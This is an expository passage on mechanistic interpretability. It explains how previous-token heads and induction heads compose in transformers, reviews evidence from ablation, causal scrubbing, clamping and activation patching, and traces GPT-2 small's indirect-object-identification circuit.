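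The measured effect also depends on the size of the change. Raising the match score from 5 to 6 moves the attention on B only from 0.980 to 0.993, because the softmax is already nearly saturated. Elhage and colleagues point out that methods that judge a token's importance by the effect of very small changes may assign little importance to the token before the one a head attends to. In our example, that token is the first A, and removing its label from B cuts the attention on B from 0.98 to 0.25.

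A score of 5 is enough here only because the text is short. With 999 other positions at a score of 0, the attention on B would be about 0.13, and the match score would have to be about 10.8 to bring it back to 0.98.

### When A has occurred more than once

In a longer text, different tokens may have followed A. In the sequence X A B Y A C X A, both B and C carry the label A, so each gets about 49% of the attention from the last A. Matching the token before A as well would favor B, because the first and last A both follow X.

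Olsson and colleagues often found heads that match several preceding tokens in this way. For such a head, the stream at B must also carry a label for the token two places back, and the query at the last A must also include the token before that A. The head therefore combines Q-composition with K-composition. If a match on the extra token adds 3 to the score, B scores 8, C still scores 5, and the attention on B rises to about 95%.

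### Passing on a position instead of a token

Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies the first A's position vector to the second A. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to the token there, B.

Moving a position forward is a simple operation if the position vectors are waves. Suppose position $t$ has the vector

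$$p_t = (\cos \omega t,\ \sin \omega t)$$

Rotating this vector by the angle $\omega$ gives $p_{t+1}$ for every $t$. Rotation is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which the induction head's query matrix can include.

We can run A B C A through this version with $\omega = 90°$, so that $p_1 = (0, 1)$, $p_2 = (-1, 0)$, $p_3 = (0, -1)$ and $p_4 = (1, 0)$. At the last A, the earlier head attends to position 1 and writes $p_1$. The induction head rotates it to $p_2$ and compares it with the position vector at each place. The dot products are 0, 1, 0 and −1. Multiplied by 5, they give B about 99% of the attention. (A single wave with this angle repeats every four positions, so a real model needs waves of several frequencies to tell all its positions apart.)

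If an experimenter overwrites $p_1$ with $p_2$ at the last A, the induction head rotates it to $p_3$ and the model predicts C. The content of the intermediate state therefore fixes the prediction in this version as well, but the state holds something different. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set the two versions side by side:

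| | Previous-token version | Position-pointer version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head writes | At B | At the second A |
| What the intermediate state encodes | Which token came before B | Where the first A stood |
| What the induction head builds from it | A key | A query |
| What the induction head matches | The current token with each label | The next position with each position |

The model can compute the label as soon as it reaches B, but it can compute the pointer only once A recurs. Every later position can attend to B, so a false label there could affect the prediction after every later A, while a false pointer at one A directly affects only the prediction made there.

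An experimenter therefore has to know which version a head uses. Removing the previous-token head would leave a purely pointer-based induction head working, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the induction head depends on no earlier state. The experimenter should instead intervene on the head that finds the earlier copy of A.

Li and colleagues compare the pointer version with contextual maintenance and retrieval, a psychological model of how people recall lists of words. In that model, remembering a word brings back the context in which the person studied it, and this context then cues neighboring words in the list, especially those that came next. The retrieved context plays much the same role as the copied position vector. This parallel is structural and doesn't show that transformers remember as people do.

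How much GPT-2 relies on pointers is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues say only that they have "seen evidence" of the mechanism. The mechanism starts with heads that attend to tokens identical to the current one. According to the forum post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2*, GPT-2 small has three heads in its first layer that attend almost entirely to such tokens. But the model does not use pointers alone. *Talking Heads* studies a previous-token head in GPT-2 small that feeds the keys of an induction head. Many other models cannot use the pointer mechanism in its simple form. They supply position only to the queries and keys, as the models of Elhage and colleagues do, so the residual stream contains no position vector for a head to copy.

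### What the weights store

Both versions depend on matrices that pair one vector with another, such as a token with its label. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe these matrices as associative memories. To store the association of an input vector $u$ with an output vector $v$, one can use the outer product $v u^T$, a matrix whose entries are the products of each entry of $v$ with each entry of $u$. A memory for many pairs adds up their outer products:

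$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^T$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between $u_i$ and $v_j$. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns only the vectors stored with $u_i$, each multiplied by its strength. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles. In 128 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.09 in magnitude, so the stored pairs interfere only a little.

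Bietti and colleagues tested this description on artificial sequences of 256 characters, from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare. But in each sequence a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, which the experimenters drew anew for every sequence, so "a" might always precede "b" in one sequence and "s" in the next. A model can learn the Shakespeare frequencies during training, but it has to get the triggers' successors from the current sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

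To see what such a model has to store, Bietti and colleagues wrote down weights for a simplified version. For each token $k$, let $e_k$ be its embedding, $\ell_k$ the label that the previous-token head writes for it, $c_k$ the value that the induction head reads from it, and $o_k$ the vector that raises its logit. Three matrices are enough for induction:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^T \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k\, \ell_k^T \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} o_k\, c_k^T$$

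$W_K^1$ pairs each position with the one before it, which makes the first head a previous-token head. $W_K^2$ pairs each token in the set $Q$ of possible triggers with its own label, so the induction head can match them. $W_O^2$ pairs each token's value with the output for the same token, so the induction head can copy the token.

These sums are a kind of table. With 256 positions and 65 characters, they contain at most 255 + 65 + 65 = 385 pairs, none of which links A to B. That link exists only in the residual stream, where the previous-token head creates it from the current text. The induction circuit can complete any of the 4,225 possible character pairs without storing any of them. Adding a character to the vocabulary adds two entries to the induction matrices, but would add 131 to a table of character pairs.

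The same model also contains a real table of character pairs. Its feed-forward layer, which takes the place of the MLP, can store the Shakespeare frequencies:

$$W_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi(j \mid i)\; o_j\, e_i^T$$

where $\pi(j \mid i)$ is the probability that character $j$ follows character $i$. This table supplies the same preferences after a given character whatever came earlier. Its output and the induction head's output add up in the residual stream, so the two can disagree. When the triggers varied, the trained model often followed the induction head. The exception was when the head's suggestion was also one of the table's top predictions, in which case the model tended to prefer the table's top predictions.

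The set $Q$ limits how general the induction head is. When Bietti and colleagues trained a model with the same triggers throughout, its induction head responded only to those characters. When they varied the triggers, the head responded to every repeated character. The first model's mechanism did use an intermediate state, but it worked only for a short list of tokens. A test would have exposed this limit only if it included tokens other than the training triggers.

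If $Q$ includes every token, the difference between a stored list and a general rule can disappear. Write the label as $\ell_k = M e_k$, where $M$ is the previous-token head's OV matrix. Then

$$W_K^2 = \Big(\sum_{k \in Q} e_k\, e_k^T\Big) M^T$$

With one-hot vectors and all tokens included, the sum in brackets is the identity matrix, so $W_K^2$ is $M^T$, which maps any label back to its token. A complete list of matching pairs therefore gives the same matrix as a general rule for comparing any token with any label. If the sum leaves out the term for C, the two matrices differ, and the head still completes A B ... A but no longer responds to a repeated C.

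Trained matrices came close to these formulas. When Bietti and colleagues trained only the induction matrices, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and $W_O^2$ had to learn its pairs before the attention matrices could learn theirs. Attention is almost uniform at that early stage, as it is when we erase the labels from A B C A. But the right successor is always somewhere in the text, so $W_O^2$ can learn to copy from a uniform average over the text. When they also trained the feed-forward layer, it began to compete with $W_O^2$ late in training, and both moved slightly away from the predicted form. One likely reason is that the feed-forward layer also receives the induction head's output and can learn to use it.

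The simplified model also uses fixed random embeddings, whereas a language model learns its embeddings and can give related words similar vectors, so tokens can match partially. In the worked example, if the label at B encoded a token whose vector had a dot product of 0.8 with A's, the score would be 4 instead of 5, and B would still get about 95% of the attention. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models complete looser patterns in a similar way, by matching and copying features more abstract than the exact token.

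## Tests of the link between the previous-token head and the induction head

Swapping two labels in the worked example A B C A changed which token the induction head copied. The labels in a trained model are harder to isolate, so most experimenters have tested the circuit less directly. Some of their results concern only one of the two heads, and others concern the link between them.

### Random tokens and eigenvalues

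Elhage and colleagues picked tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and gave their two-layer model three copies of the sequence in a row. In the second and third copies, the induction heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works on arbitrary inputs, our third question. But it is weak evidence about the link, because Elhage and colleagues observed the induction heads without changing the previous-token head. A head that used copied positions instead of labels could pass the same test, as could many heads in larger models whose inputs nobody has traced. Tom Lieberum reports, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, that he applied their behavioral definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward.

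The eigenvalue test uses the weights of both heads. It relies on two matrices with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary:

$$M_{\text{match}} = W_E^T\, W^2_{QK}\, W^1_{OV}\, W_E \qquad M_{\text{copy}} = W_U\, W^2_{OV}\, W_E$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the previous-token head and the induction head. An entry of $M_{\text{match}}$ gives the attention score that the induction head assigns to a position when the current token is $a$ and the token before that position is $b$. An entry of $M_{\text{copy}}$ gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. If the theory of induction is right, both matrices should have larger entries where the two tokens are the same.

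Reading billions of entries is impractical, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each matrix by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that the combination promotes itself. The summary is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Three small matrices illustrate how it behaves:

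$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the left-hand matrix, each token promotes itself more strongly than the other, and the eigenvalues of 3 and 1 give a summary of 1. The middle matrix pairs each token with the other one, and its eigenvalues of 1 and −1 give a summary of 0. The right-hand matrix also gives 1, although its second token promotes the first five times as strongly as itself. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the summary is not a fully robust definition of copying.

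All the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model had strongly positive summaries for both matrices. The researchers considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition with the previous-token head. But the composition score measures only the size of a link. Reversing the sign of $M_{\text{match}}$ would make the induction head attend less to matching tokens instead of more, without changing the composition score.

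The test is evidence that the previous-token head writes in a form that makes the induction head attend to matches. But it examines only the weights, so it does not show how much the model relies on this route when other heads are also writing to the residual stream.

### What ablation leaves in place

Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models and measured the effect on in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They scored this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. After early training, the loss was typically about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, so the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability there as at the 50th, in geometric average.

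In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary statistics and from the earlier text, so when an ablation damages the ordinary predictions, the earlier text can improve them more.

These ablations by Olsson and colleagues provide little evidence about the link. For the results in their main table, they removed a head's output but preserved its effect on the attention patterns of later heads. Like the path ablation by Elhage and colleagues, this leaves K-composition intact, so it removes every effect of the previous-token head except the one we are interested in.

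Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets a separate $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at B is almost the same as A's key, while the value at B still comes from B. A single head can then attend to B with a query that matches A, without an earlier head.

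One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier in training than usual. (Sanford and colleagues' lower bound does not apply here because it assumes that each key in a single layer depends only on the token at its own position.) The experiment supports the claim that one-layer models need keys that depend on the preceding token, but it doesn't show that a previous-token head provides this dependence in ordinary models. Because a model with smeared keys can complete repeated patterns without one head acting on another, induction behavior alone cannot establish that the link between the two heads exists.

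Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research used a method called causal scrubbing to test whether an account of induction was complete. The experimenter first states which routes through the model matter for a behavior, then rewrites the model as an equivalent computation in which each route has its own text input. The routes that supposedly matter get the real text, and the others get an unrelated text. The model's loss should stay the same if the account is complete, and rise if the account omits a route that matters, because the unrelated text disrupts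 that route.

The Redwood group studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads. The group tested them on web text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran entirely on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The group scored each later hypothesis by the percentage of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

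In the simplest hypothesis, which is the account in the previous section, the induction head's query comes only from the current token's embedding, its values only from the embeddings of the tokens it attends to, and its keys only from the labels. The group defined the labels as only what the previous-token head copies from the position just before, and took that head's attention pattern from the unrelated text.

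| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the usual attention of every first-layer head to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaving the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
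| Treating the same-token heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The 79% in the top row is the most direct evidence about the link. The induction heads still provided most of their benefit when everything in their keys except the labels came from an unrelated text, so the labels are nearly all the keys need to contain. The 79% is not the share of induction that passes through the labels, however, because the group measured recovery from a baseline in which the heads' queries and values were wrong as well as their keys. Such a percentage can in principle exceed 100 or fall below 0.

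The much lower figure of 35% for the full account doesn't show that the link itself is weak, because the errors from the three changes compound. In every row, the result for all three changes is close to the product of the three separate results. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36. The largest error is in the queries.

The simple account left out three things:

- Other first-layer heads also attend partly to the current or previous token, so the induction heads receive an altered version of each token as well as its plain embedding.
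- Like many heads that Olsson and colleagues found, the induction heads respond to matches of more than one token, such as " D" and "urs" in a repeated "Dursley".
- Three first-layer heads often attend to copies of the current token elsewhere in the text.

The last of these explains the bottom two rows of the table. A first-layer head's only input is embeddings, so attending to another copy of "urs" gives the same output as attending to the current one. The attention pattern varies from text to text while the output barely changes. When the group replaced these heads' patterns with patterns from an unrelated text, they removed information that the queries depend on. Treating the heads as if they always attended to the current token restored most of that information, and this hypothesis is more specific than one that leaves the heads intact.

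In a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reports that he and his colleagues at Redwood had found a similar imbalance in other two-layer models. They replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact single-token matches and to the start of the text reversed about 65%, and adding two-token matches reversed another 10 percentage points. The textbook description therefore fits the previous-token head very closely but leaves out some of the attention that the induction head uses.

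### Removing the label's effect on attention

Neither causal scrubbing nor Olsson and colleagues' main ablations removed the previous-token head's effect on later attention while leaving its other effects in place. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, came closest to doing so. They trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs on a small classification task. Each sequence contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a picture of one of the two characters again. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer is 0. The pairing of characters with labels changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to read it from the current one. (These labels are part of the input, so the rest of this discussion calls what a previous-token head writes its "output".)

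The trained model was right 99.99% of the time and did well with characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training. Singh and colleagues used attention patterns to identify three previous-token heads in the first layer. They then ran two tests in which they set the outputs of selected first-layer heads to zero. In one, they restored the second layer's attention patterns to their normal values, and in the other, they restored its value vectors.

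| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer attention restored | Accuracy with second-layer values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Removing the previous-token heads barely changes accuracy if the second layer's attention is kept normal. If only the second layer's values are kept normal, accuracy falls by 30 points, towards the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. In a separate test, removing every first-layer head's direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. The previous-token heads therefore affect the answer almost entirely by changing where second-layer heads attend.

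Our first question was whether the previous-token heads affect the induction heads directly, and this is strong evidence that they do. No other layer lies between the two sets of heads, and restoring the values blocks the main alternative path. The ablation does not separate effects through the second layer's keys from effects through its queries, although the theory of induction predicts that the keys matter.

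It also gives indirect evidence on whether the content of the earlier state matters. The second layer can attend to the right label only if it has information about which character came before each label. A signal that merely switched the induction heads on would be the same at both labels, so it could not guide that choice. The previous-token heads therefore most likely supply the character's identity. Singh and colleagues did not test this directly by replacing one character's identity with another's and checking whether the answer changed accordingly.

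The bottom row of the table shows that the other five first-layer heads affect what the second layer copies. This is V-composition, which Elhage and colleagues found unimportant in their two-layer model. Removing all eight first-layer heads, with attention restored, gives 55% accuracy, more than removing only these five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads' outputs can also enter the second layer's values and interfere there.

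The links between individual heads are harder to separate. When Singh and colleagues removed one previous-token head at a time, only one of the three seemed to matter much. They then reversed the procedure, keeping one head active in each layer while preserving the second layer's values. Now all three previous-token heads could support at least one strong induction head:

| Previous-token head | Induction heads it could support |
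|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 |
| Head 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | 1 and 3 |

The best pair, head 2 with induction head 3, reached 90% accuracy. Removing one head had hidden the other links because the remaining heads could do much the same work. The induction heads also overlapped. The strongest reached about 98% by itself, and the others together did about as well. The circuit in this model is better described as a link between a group of previous-token heads and a group of induction heads, because the evidence for that link is stronger than the evidence for any particular pair.

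### How the pair forms during training

Induction heads usually appear suddenly. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, they formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had no bump. The timing connects induction heads to in-context learning, but other combinations of heads may have formed in the same period.

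A link between two heads would help to explain the suddenness, because a previous-token head is of little use for induction until a later head reads its output, and the later head has nothing to match until that output exists. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is a product of parts that training must learn together. In its simplest form, with three numbers and a target of 1, the loss is

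$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1 - abc)\, bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient for $a$ has a magnitude of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ instead start at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Training is slow while every part is weak and speeds up as the parts begin to support one another.

To find the parts of the induction circuit, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which forces some of the model's activations to be correct throughout training while the rest of the model learns. For these experiments, they kept only the strongest induction head active in the second layer.

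Singh and colleagues gave the model one head with perfect attention to the previous token, but this changed little, and the model still learned in a sudden jump. To supply the whole output of a previous-token head, they used two passes. In the first pass, the second layer received "A A 0 B A" in place of "A 0 B 1 A", so that each position except the first and last held the token before it. They saved the resulting attention patterns and used them in a second pass on the original sequence. The jump then took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000, but it did not disappear.

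When Singh and colleagues also supplied perfect matching, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. When they supplied perfect copying instead, the loss plateaued briefly and then dropped quickly. When they supplied both the first-layer output and copying, so that the model only had to learn to match, the loss again fell almost smoothly. They concluded that three parts must develop together: the previous-token head's attention and output, the match between queries and keys, and the copying of the answer.

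Experiments that varied the training data support this division. Using more kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two parts and treated copying as easy.

Clamping gives causal evidence about how the circuit develops, not about what one head does to another in the finished model. One of the control experiments is more informative about the link. Singh and colleagues took the trained first layer from one model and trained a new second layer to use it. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random starting weights than when the first layer came from a model with a different start. All the first layers contained working previous-token heads, but these heads wrote to different directions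 of the residual stream. The later head therefore has to learn which directions the earlier head uses.

### Token and concept induction in larger models

In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met the random-token definition and also performed more abstract tasks. One head in a 40-layer model attended to the corresponding words when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another helped classify lines of text by their pattern and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct class. These observations show how widely such heads can generalise, but they don't identify which earlier heads influence them.

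Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested the role of induction heads in four language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name made of several tokens. For example, a model might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to repeat the word, a token induction head attends to "w", while a concept induction head tends to attend to "wing", the end of the word.

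To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a sequence that repeated some random tokens and saved each head's output just before the next item should recur. They then inserted this output into a run with a different first half. A head got a high token-copying score if its output made the next random token more likely. For concept copying, they measured whether the inserted output raised the probability of a word's second token, which the model would predict one step later. A head that does this probably carries information about the whole word. The highest-scoring heads on the two measures hardly overlapped.

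They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense sequences, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing concept induction heads made it worse at both tasks and left nonsense copying intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. With 32 token induction heads removed, it tended to paraphrase a sentence that it should have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b.

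Feucht and colleagues also changed what the concept heads wrote. They took the outputs of 80 such heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt that translated "child" and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. Llama-2-7b then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". The inserted content determined which meaning the model expressed, and the rest of the model determined the language. This is the kind of evidence our second question calls for, but it concerns the route from an induction head to the output, not the route from a previous-token head to an induction head.

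The label from a previous-token head cannot by itself explain where a concept induction head attends. Suppose X is followed by "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and X then occurs again. The previous-token head writes X into the stream at "w", where a token induction head should attend. At "wing", where a concept head should attend, it writes "ax", so a search for X finds no match. Either an earlier component carries information about X further along the word, or the concept head finds the word in some other way. Feucht and colleagues did not trace this step. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had scored highly on token copying earlier in training, so they may have developed from ordinary induction heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

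The importance of token induction heads also depends on the task. Feucht and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that function vector heads contribute most when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. These heads output a representation of the task itself, such as giving a word's opposite. When Feucht and colleagues moved these outputs between translation prompts, Llama-2-7b kept the word's meaning and changed the language, the reverse of what happened with concept heads. In both Llama models, however, the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the strongest function vector head, so the two groups overlap.

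## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The induction heads in the previous section mostly raised the logit of the token they attended to. GPT-2 small also uses two of its induction heads in a task where that token is not the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this task through the 26 attention heads that make up the indirect-object circuit.

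### The task

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" names two people, repeats one name as the giver's, and stops where the receiver's name belongs. Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second "John", S1+1 is the position just after S1, and END is the last position, where the model predicts the missing name.

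Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Each word they filled in was a single token, so corresponding words had the same positions in every sentence from a template. The templates came in two orders, with either the IO or the subject first. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the IO a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

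These figures compare only the two names. The IO's average probability was 49%, so some other word could still rank first. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is roughly 80%.

A larger disagreement is over whether GPT-2 small reliably prefers the IO to the subject. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that it did so on only 57% of prompts and concluded that the model does not solve the task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a mean logit difference of 3.73 and a preference for the right name on every prompt. Its prompts closely followed one of the original sentence patterns, so the 57% figure may come from different wording in the first paper's prompts.

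*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that fit the original subject-first templates and found that the model fails for some names, such as "Lisa". The circuit therefore describes the model's average behavior on one family of sentences.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with path patching, which tests only the direct route from a sender head to a receiver. The receiver is either the query, key or value of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

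The replacement activations come from a second sentence with the same template but three random names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call these sentences the ABC distribution. No name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. They also used averages over ABC sentences for their ablations, because every original sentence repeats a name and averages over those sentences would have kept information that helps with the task.

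For one sender and one receiver, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run the model on the ABC sentence and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's ABC output inserted and every other head held at its output from step 1. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation, and save the query, key or value that the receiver would now have.
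4. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with the saved vector, let the model compute everything after it as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Suppose the sender outputs 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the ABC sentence, a head in between outputs three times the sender's output, and a receiver adds the two. On the original sentence, the receiver gets 1 + 3 = 4. Ordinary patching changes the sender's output to 0, which also changes the middle head's output to 0, so the receiver gets 0. Path patching holds the middle head at 3, so the receiver gets 3, and the drop of 1 is the sender's direct effect.

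If an MLP did the tripling instead, path patching would recompute it and the receiver would get 0. So a "direct" route may pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. This doesn't quite meet Woodward's requirement that everything else stay fixed, and MLPs matter in this task. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together lowers it to −1.1. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work.

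Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of sentences. If the logit difference falls, the route carried information that helped the model choose the right name. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to hypotheses about any number of paths.

### From the repeated name to the answer

Researchers label a head by its layer and its place in that layer, both counted from 0, so 4.11 is head 11 in layer 4. For the example sentence, the main chain runs as follows.

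| Heads | Write at | Attend mainly to | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 | S1+1 ("went") | S1 (first "John") | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 | S2 (second "John") | S1 (first "John") | Values of the inhibition heads |
| Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | S2 (second "John") | S1+1 ("went") | Values of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | END ("to") | S2 (second "John") | Queries of the name-mover heads |
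| Name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | END ("to") | IO ("Mary") | Logits |

The previous-token heads add a label at "went" that encodes "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match the current token with that label and attend to "went", while the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write to the stream at the second "John", so the stream there now contains information that this name has occurred before, and where.

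The model predicts the name four tokens later, at "to", where the inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information into the stream. The copied information enters the queries of the name-mover heads and reduces their attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead and raise its logit.

The result resembles a simple rule: list the names in the sentence, drop any that occur twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits, asking at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones they had just found.

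### Copying by the name-mover heads

The first search used the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head at END as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, because these negative heads lower the logits of the names they attend to.

The three heads that helped put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Over 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

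That correlation could be specific to those sentences, so Wang and colleagues also examined the heads' OV matrices. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that gives all its attention to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 cases in which the name's logit was among the five highest. It was above 95% for all three name-mover heads and below 20% for an average head.

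A name-mover head will thus copy almost any name it attends to. The choice of "Mary" over "John" depends on what directs its attention.

### The inhibition heads and the name-movers' queries

A name-mover head at "to" compares its query with the keys at "Mary" and the first "John". Both keys come from positions before the second "John", and later words can't affect earlier positions in GPT-2, so neither key can contain information about which name will be repeated. The query is therefore the only way that information can affect which of the two positions the head attends to more.

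Wang and colleagues focused on the queries for a similar reason, and did not study the name-movers' keys and values further. They path-patched each earlier head into the name-movers' queries at END. The logit difference dropped significantly for four of them (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which on average gave 0.51 of their attention to S2.

They then patched all four heads at once, and the name-movers' attention shifted away from the IO and towards S1, which is why they called the four heads S-Inhibition Heads. The altered queries made the name-movers attend more to the name that the inhibition heads normally suppress. This is a more specific effect than a drop in performance, which could occur if the name-movers simply stopped working.

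Some invented scores show how a change in the query can do this. Suppose that in the 14-token example sentence, a name-mover's scaled scores are 4 for "Mary", 4 for the first "John" and 0 for the rest. Each of the two names then gets about 45% of the attention. If the inhibition heads change the query so that the first "John" scores only 1, its share falls to about 4% and the share of "Mary" rises to about 79%, even though the inhibition heads have added nothing to the representation of "Mary".

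*Talking Heads* adds evidence from the weights. It splits each head's matrices into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction. One component of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with name-mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for the head's components. Deleting the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head at a time generally reduced the gap between 9.9's attention to the IO and its attention to S1 by 7 to 14%, although deleting it from 7.3 had little effect. These are sizable effects for removing one of 64 components from one of four heads.

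### What the inhibition heads read at the second "John"

The inhibition heads reduce attention to S1 but don't attend to S1 themselves, so they must get information about its position from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues path-patched earlier heads into the inhibition heads' queries, keys and values. Patching into the queries had no significant effect. Patching into the values had the largest effect, and four of the earlier heads affected the values strongly.

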